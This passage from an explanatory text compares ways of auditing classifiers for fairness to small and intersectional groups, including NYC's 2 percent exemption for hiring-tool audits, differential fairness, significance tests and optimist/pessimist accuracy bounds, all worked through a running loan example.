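Dropping the small combinations could leave a model unfair to a large group, such as women, whose members are spread across them. Kim and colleagues therefore also list every value of a single attribute and every pair of values. They compare each group on the list with everyone outside it. They call the result subgroup-subset fairness because each group is a set of one or more full combinations. In the Communities data, the 18 attributes give up to 36 single values and 612 pairs. Kim and colleagues set the cut-off at 1 percent of the records, so at most five of the 1,180 full combinations are large enough to qualify.

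The DRAF program trains a predictor against a second model, called a discriminator, which is trained to predict from people's scores whether they belong to a given set. If it can't, the scores are distributed alike inside and outside the set. Training a separate discriminator for each of several hundred sets would take a lot of computing, so DRAF trains one discriminator to predict a weighted mixture of all the memberships, while adjusting the weights to make the mixture as predictable as possible. In the experiments, nearly all the weight ended up on a single set, so DRAF was in effect finding the set whose scores differed most from everyone else's and correcting the predictor for it.

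On the Adult and Dutch census data, DRAF did about as well as the method of Kearns and colleagues and a simpler method that equalizes rates for single attributes. On the Communities data, it beat the simpler method on both single attributes and full combinations of attributes, but it beat the method of Kearns and colleagues only on single attributes.

These results reveal little about small groups, because Kim and colleagues score full combinations by their largest weighted disparity. They also used this score and accuracy to choose the cut-off for each dataset, so the groups that a cut-off removes had almost no influence on where it was set. A separate experiment that sorted groups by size is more informative. Large groups stayed fair at every cut-off, medium-sized ones needed a moderate cut-off, and small ones were not assured of fairness even at a low cut-off. Kim and colleagues conclude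 that a model can't learn to be fair to tiny groups from so little data, and recommend a moderate cut-off.

A cut-off also makes the audit depend on how finely the auditor divides people. If the auditor split C into five age bands of 180 people, each would have a share of 1.8 percent, and all 900 members would drop out at a 2 percent cut-off unless C itself stayed on the list. A cut-off based on share also has the same flaw as a weight based on share, because the auditor would ignore D even in a sample of a million. A cut-off at a fixed number of people would avoid this second problem.

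### The 2 percent provisions in employment rules

New York City bars employers from using an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The auditor calculates the tool's selection rate for each sex, each race or ethnicity, and each combination of the two. A category's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by that of the most selected category. Employers must publish the ratios, but the city sets no minimum for them.

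The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) lets an auditor leave out the impact ratio for a category that makes up less than 2 percent of the data. The published summary must give the auditor's reason, the number of applicants in the category and their selection rate. The department added this exemption after public comments on its second draft. AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, lists the rule as enacted, with the exemption, in its entry *NYC Rules Amendment for Automated Employment Decisionmaking Tools*.

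An auditor could therefore leave out D's impact ratio. In the loan example, the classifier approves 40 percent of D and 71.9 percent of everyone else, so the ratio would be at most 0.56. A reader could still calculate it from the published rates, which is an advantage over the weighted condition, under which an auditor need only report that the classifier passed.

The notice includes a worked example with 2,571 applicants, 2 percent of whom is about 51 people. The 17 Native American women have an impact ratio of 0.789, the lowest in the example and the only one below 0.8. The example reports this ratio, but an auditor could have left it out. The argument for leaving it out is that the tool selected 7 of the 17 women, and selecting one more would have raised the ratio to 0.90.

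A second example in the notice has only 168 applicants. Its smallest categories have four people each, or 2.4 percent of the data, which is too large a share to exclude. The auditor must therefore calculate a ratio for a group of four, but could leave out a category of 19,000 people in an audit of a million.

The federal Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures call for employers to check each year for adverse impact on every racial, ethnic or sex group that makes up at least 2 percent of the local labor force or of the relevant workforce. Because this is a share of a wider population rather than of the audited data, a group that is rare among applicants can still qualify.

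The Guidelines may not last much longer. According to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations*, four federal agencies adopted them in 1978. On June 9, 2026, the Justice Department issued an opinion that they are unlawful and unconstitutional because they encourage race-conscious decisions. The federal personnel office, OPM, then removed references to them from its regulations. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) plans to rescind them. According to the National Law Review, the EEOC's agenda projected a final rule in November 2026 that would take effect in January 2027 and let other agencies keep applying the Guidelines. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposed rescission has gone to the White House for review.

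New York's department describes its calculations as consistent with the Guidelines, but the city's rule doesn't depend on them because it contains its own formula and 2 percent exemption. The rule takes its list of categories from the EEO-1 report, a federal form on which employers count their staff by sex and race. EEOC (2026), a proposed rule published in July, would abolish that form, and the city might then have to write its own list.

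### Ratios between every pair of groups

The differential fairness measure of Foulds and colleagues compares pairs of groups and has no term for size. Written as a condition, it is:

e^(−ε) ≤ rate in G / rate in H ≤ e^ε, for every outcome and every pair of groups G and H.

A smaller ε is stricter, and ε = 0 requires equal rates. Foulds and colleagues modeled this measure on the 80 percent (or four-fifths) rule in the Uniform Guidelines. A ratio of 0.8 corresponds to ε = −ln 0.8 = 0.223.

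The four-fifths rule applies only to the favorable outcome, while differential fairness also covers the unfavorable one. In an example from Foulds and colleagues, a university admits 78.0 percent of applicants of one gender and 82.6 percent of the other. The ratio of admission rates is 0.94, well above the 0.8 that the four-fifths rule requires. But the rejection rates are 22.0 and 17.4 percent, and their ratio is 1.26, just above 1.25, the limit under differential fairness that corresponds to four fifths.

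Foulds and colleagues compare rates of decisions, but the same formula works for accuracy. In the running example, the ratio of D's accuracy to A's is 0.60/0.90 = 0.67, which fails a four-fifths test. The ratios for B and C are 0.96 and 0.89, so only D fails. If the auditor also compares error rates, as differential fairness requires, errors are 4 times as common for D as for A, twice as common for C and 1.4 times as common for B. All three groups then exceed the limit of 1.25, because a limit on ratios is very hard to meet when an outcome is rare.

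Like the plain condition, the limit on ratios holds for larger groups if it holds for the smaller groups within them, because a larger group's rate is an average of the smaller groups' rates. An auditor who checks every full combination of ten yes-or-no attributes therefore doesn't need to check the 58,024 groups defined by only some of the attributes. Weighted disparities don't have this property. On the COMPAS data, the largest weighted disparity that Foulds and colleagues measured was higher for gender alone (0.066) than for race and gender combined (0.060), although the log of the largest ratio was lower for gender alone (0.93 versus 1.32).

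The limit also applies to benefits. If people assign any non-negative value to each decision, the average benefit in one group is at most e^ε times the average in another.

Group size matters again when the auditor has to estimate the rates. With 100 members of D, a 95 percent interval for the accuracy ratio runs from about 0.57 to 0.78, so the data clearly show a breach of the four-fifths rule. With 10 members and the same measured accuracy, the interval would run from about 0.40 to 1.11, so D might be better served than A. If a small group has no correct decisions, its measured accuracy and its ratio to A's accuracy are both zero, which makes ε infinite.

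To keep the ratios finite, Foulds and colleagues add a small constant to each count, as if the auditor had seen a few extra people with each outcome. Suppose a group has two members and the classifier is wrong about both. Adding one imaginary correct decision and one imaginary error gives an accuracy of 1/4. A's accuracy is 3.6 times this group's and 1.5 times D's, so two unlucky people still count as a worse case than D after the correction.

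Training a classifier to meet a target ratio is also hard. Foulds and colleagues penalized classifiers for any ratio above 1.25. The largest ratio between groups' rates of the same decision fell from 8.3 to 5.3 on the Adult data and from 2.5 to 2.0 on COMPAS. The penalty used predicted probabilities, and ratios calculated from those probabilities came closer to the target, at 1.5 and 1.3. A developer who wants the final decisions to satisfy the four-fifths rule can't assume that such a penalty will be enough.

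### Testing whether a difference could be chance

Ferrara and colleagues replace the limit on the gap with a significance test. They start by assuming that a group has the same true rate as everyone else, and report a violation if the data would be unlikely under that assumption, usually with a probability below 5 percent. They developed the method for approval rates, but it works for accuracy too.

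For large groups they use a Wald test, which divides the difference between two rates by its standard error:

z = (rate in G − rate elsewhere) / √(p(1 − p)/n + r(1 − r)/N).

Here p is the rate in the group and n is the number of people in it, and r and N are the rate and number of people for everyone else. The difference is significant at the 5 percent level if z is above 1.96 or below −1.96.

| Group | Accuracy minus everyone else's | Standard error | z |
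|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.060 | 0.0070 | 8.6 |
| B | −0.023 | 0.0074 | −3.1 |
| C | −0.084 | 0.0138 | −6.1 |
| D | −0.279 | 0.0491 | −5.7 |

All four differences are significant, including B's, though its accuracy is only 2.3 points below everyone else's. With enough data, the test flags any true difference, however trivial. Ferrara and colleagues present this as an advantage because auditors who use a fixed threshold can overlook small disparities in large groups. An auditor would still have to decide which differences are big enough to matter, since the test doesn't measure that.

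The Wald test is unreliable when counts are small. One group in the Adult data had two members in the test set, and the Wald interval for the difference in their approval rate ran from −0.204 to −0.192. Two people are too few to estimate a rate that precisely. The interval is so narrow because both got the same decision, which makes the term p(1 − p) almost zero. The bootstrap gave the same interval, since every resample of two identical decisions is the same.

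For small counts Ferrara and colleagues therefore use a Bayesian test. It divides people into four cells, according to whether they belong to the group and which decision they got. The auditor starts by treating every possible division of the population among the cells as equally likely, then uses the data to update how plausible each division is. A computer draws many divisions in proportion to their plausibility and calculates the difference between the group's rate and everyone else's in each. If the middle 95 percent of these differences does not include zero, the auditor reports a violation. For the group of two, this interval ran from −0.190 to 0.488. For a group of 1,522, it was nearly identical to the Wald interval.

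The auditor switches to the Bayesian test when any of the four cells contains fewer than 30 people, which can happen even in a group of more than 30. D has 60 correct decisions and 40 errors, so the Wald test applies. If its accuracy were 0.75, it would have 25 errors and the Bayesian test would apply. On the Adult data, the number of violations over 20 random splits was 1,159 with a threshold of 1 and 1,097 with a threshold of 30. The number hardly changed for thresholds between 10 and 1,000, so the choice of 30 is not critical.

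The number of rejections a small group needs before the test can find a disadvantage rises with the overall rejection rate. For a group of 10, Ferrara and colleagues' minimum is 6 at an overall rate of 30 percent, 8 at 40 percent and 9 at 50 percent. In a later doctoral thesis, *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, Ferrara (2026) calls the range with too little data to find unfairness a "no-power zone".

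At low overall rates these minimums are too lenient. If all k members of a group get the bad outcome, the lower end of the Bayesian interval for the group's rate is 0.025^(1/(k + 1)). This first exceeds 0.90 at k = 35, which matches the published minimum for an overall rate of 90 percent. At k = 1 it is 0.158, which is higher than the error rate of about 0.12 in the running example, so a group of one whose member got a wrong decision would count as significantly disadvantaged. An auditor who tested all 10,000 one-person groups would flag 1,240 of them, or 12.4 percent, when a 5 percent test should flag about 5 percent at most. The excess comes from the starting assumption that an error rate of 0.9 is as likely as one of 0.1. An auditor could avoid it by assuming instead that rates close to the overall one are more likely.

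Ferrara and colleagues compared their method with a fixed threshold of 0.1 on four datasets. In some small COMPAS groups, the measured differences exceeded the threshold but were not significant. For one of these groups, the difference exceeded the threshold in about half of the 20 random splits, while the test result was the same in all of them. In one large Adult group, the difference was significant but below the threshold. They also plotted each group's weighted disparity and found that no single threshold separated the groups with significant differences from the others. These results show that the two rules can lead to different conclusions, but not which rule is right, because the comparison used the significance test to define which violations were real.

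A non-significant result doesn't show that the classifier is fair. If D had 100 members and its true accuracy were 5 points below everyone else's, the Bayesian test would miss the difference about two times in three. If the auditor found 17 errors among the 100, the interval would run from about 1 point better than everyone else to 13 points worse. It includes zero, so the test finds no violation, but it also includes differences that most people would consider serious. "No violation" can mean that the rates are close or that the auditor has little data, so the interval is more useful than the verdict. A developer who only needs the verdict has an incentive to keep the group small.

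A significant difference does not always show unfairness either. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, argue that when groups' circumstances differ, even a model that is the best possible for every group will usually perform differently across them. In the loan example, 80 percent of all applicants would repay but only 60 percent of D would, so approving everyone would be right 80 percent of the time overall and 60 percent of the time for D. Some of D's shortfall may therefore reflect a harder prediction problem, although the classifier's result for D is still poor, since it is no better than approving everyone. Pfohl and colleagues suggest reweighting the data to make groups alike in relevant respects before comparing them, and stating assumptions about why the groups differ.

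### A minimum level with a margin of error

Himmelreich and colleagues offer two versions of their minimum standard, under which accuracy must reach some level c in every group. The versions differ in who has the burden of proof. The optimist assumes that the model is fair until the data show otherwise, and the pessimist assumes the opposite. For a group with accuracy m and n members, the bounds are

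m + 1.64 √(m(1 − m)/n) for the optimist, and

m − 1.64 √(m(1 − m)/n) for the pessimist.

Each metric is the lowest bound for any group.

| Group | Members | Accuracy | Pessimist's bound | Optimist's bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6,000 | 0.90 | 0.894 | 0.906 |
| B | 3,000 | 0.86 | 0.850 | 0.870 |
| C | 900 | 0.80 | 0.778 | 0.822 |
| D | 100 | 0.60 | 0.520 | 0.680 |

D determines both metrics. If the required level is 0.70, the classifier fails even by the optimist's standard. If it is 0.60, the classifier passes by the optimist's standard but fails by the pessimist's. For required levels between 0.52 and 0.68, the data don't show whether the classifier passes, and reporting both numbers makes this clear.

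A group's margin depends only on its number of members, so adding a million people from other groups would not change D's bounds. The required level is also the same for every group, so both metrics meet the demand for minimal justice. But neither limits inequality above that level. With enough data, a classifier with an accuracy of 0.99 for A and 0.75 for D could satisfy both at a level of 0.70.

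New data can move the two metrics in opposite directions. If the sample had only 10 members of D, with the same accuracy of 0.60, D's bounds would be about 0.35 and 0.85. The optimist's metric would then be C's bound, 0.82, so D's poor results would not affect it. Recruiting 90 more members would lower the optimist's metric to 0.68 and raise the pessimist's from 0.35 to 0.52. Himmelreich and colleagues acknowledge that the optimist's version may therefore discourage data collection, which is the fault they find in the weighted condition.

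They tested whether this happens on 18 public datasets, after discarding two on which their models made no errors. For each dataset they found the group that determined each metric, then trained models with 10 to 100 percent of that group's records. Both metrics tended to rise as they added records, because the models became more accurate. However, as in their experiment on the weighted condition, they measured accuracy partly on the training records, which probably accounts for some of the rise.

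In their results, the pessimist's metric came from a group of 12 people or fewer in 6 of the 18 datasets. In the Adult data, it came from 10 men in their sixties whose race was recorded as "other", while the optimist's came from 4,256 white men in their fifties. The optimist's metric never came from a group of fewer than 27 people. With a long list of groups, a pessimist will usually learn that the smallest ones are too small, while an optimist will mostly learn about large ones.

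The formula fails for the smallest groups. In one dataset, the pessimist's metric for a group of one was −0.11, which is impossible for an accuracy. In a single test, the margin of error for a group of one is always zero, so one wrong decision would put both metrics at 0, as if the auditor were certain. Ferrara and colleagues replaced the Wald test for small counts because of the same flaw. With the flat starting assumption of their Bayesian test, the optimist's bound after one wrong decision would be 0.78 instead of 0.

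### Many tests at once

An auditor who tests 2,592 groups at the 5 percent level can expect about 130 false alarms even if the classifier treats every group equally. Ferrara and colleagues' procedure tests each group separately and does not correct for this. The usual remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5 percent by the number of tests. This keeps the chance of any false alarm to at most 5 percent.

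The correction makes each test less sensitive. With four groups, the multiplier in the optimist's bound rises from 1.64 to 2.24, and D's bound rises from 0.68 to 0.71. With 2,592 groups, the multiplier is about 4.1 and D's bound is 0.80. So D would fail a required level of 0.70 if the auditor tested only D, but pass if the auditor also tested three other groups. D's difference from everyone else, with a z of −5.7, is still significant after a correction for 2,592 tests, but B's, with a z of −3.1, is not.

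Himmelreich and colleagues recommend the correction when group memberships are independent and leave overlapping groups for later work. The guarantee also holds when groups overlap, because the chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances. But the correction is then stricter than it needs to be. For example, tests on women and on women over 60 use many of the same people, so their errors tend to coincide. Cherian and Candès's bootstrap method takes this overlap into account.

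The pessimist's metric does not need the correction. To declare the model fair at level c, the auditor must show that every group exceeds c. If one group is truly below c, the auditor can wrongly declare the model fair only if that group passes its own test by luck. The chance of this is at most about 5 percent, however many other groups are on the list. A long list does make it harder to declare the model fair, because it adds small groups with low bounds.

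### Share, number or neither

The table sets these rules beside the plain and weighted conditions. The verdicts use accuracy in the running example, with D's 100 members.

| Rule | Size that matters | Groups that fail |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted disparity of at most 0.01 | Share | A |
| Gap of at most 0.05, for groups with at least 2 percent of people | Share | C (D is not tested) |
| Gap of at most 0.05, for all groups | Neither, except that shares affect the overall rate | C, D |
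| Accuracy at least four fifths of the best group's | Neither in the definition; number when estimating | D |
| No significant difference from everyone else | Number | A, B, C, D |
| Optimist's bound of at least 0.70 | Number | D |
| Pessimist's bound of at least 0.70 | Number | D |
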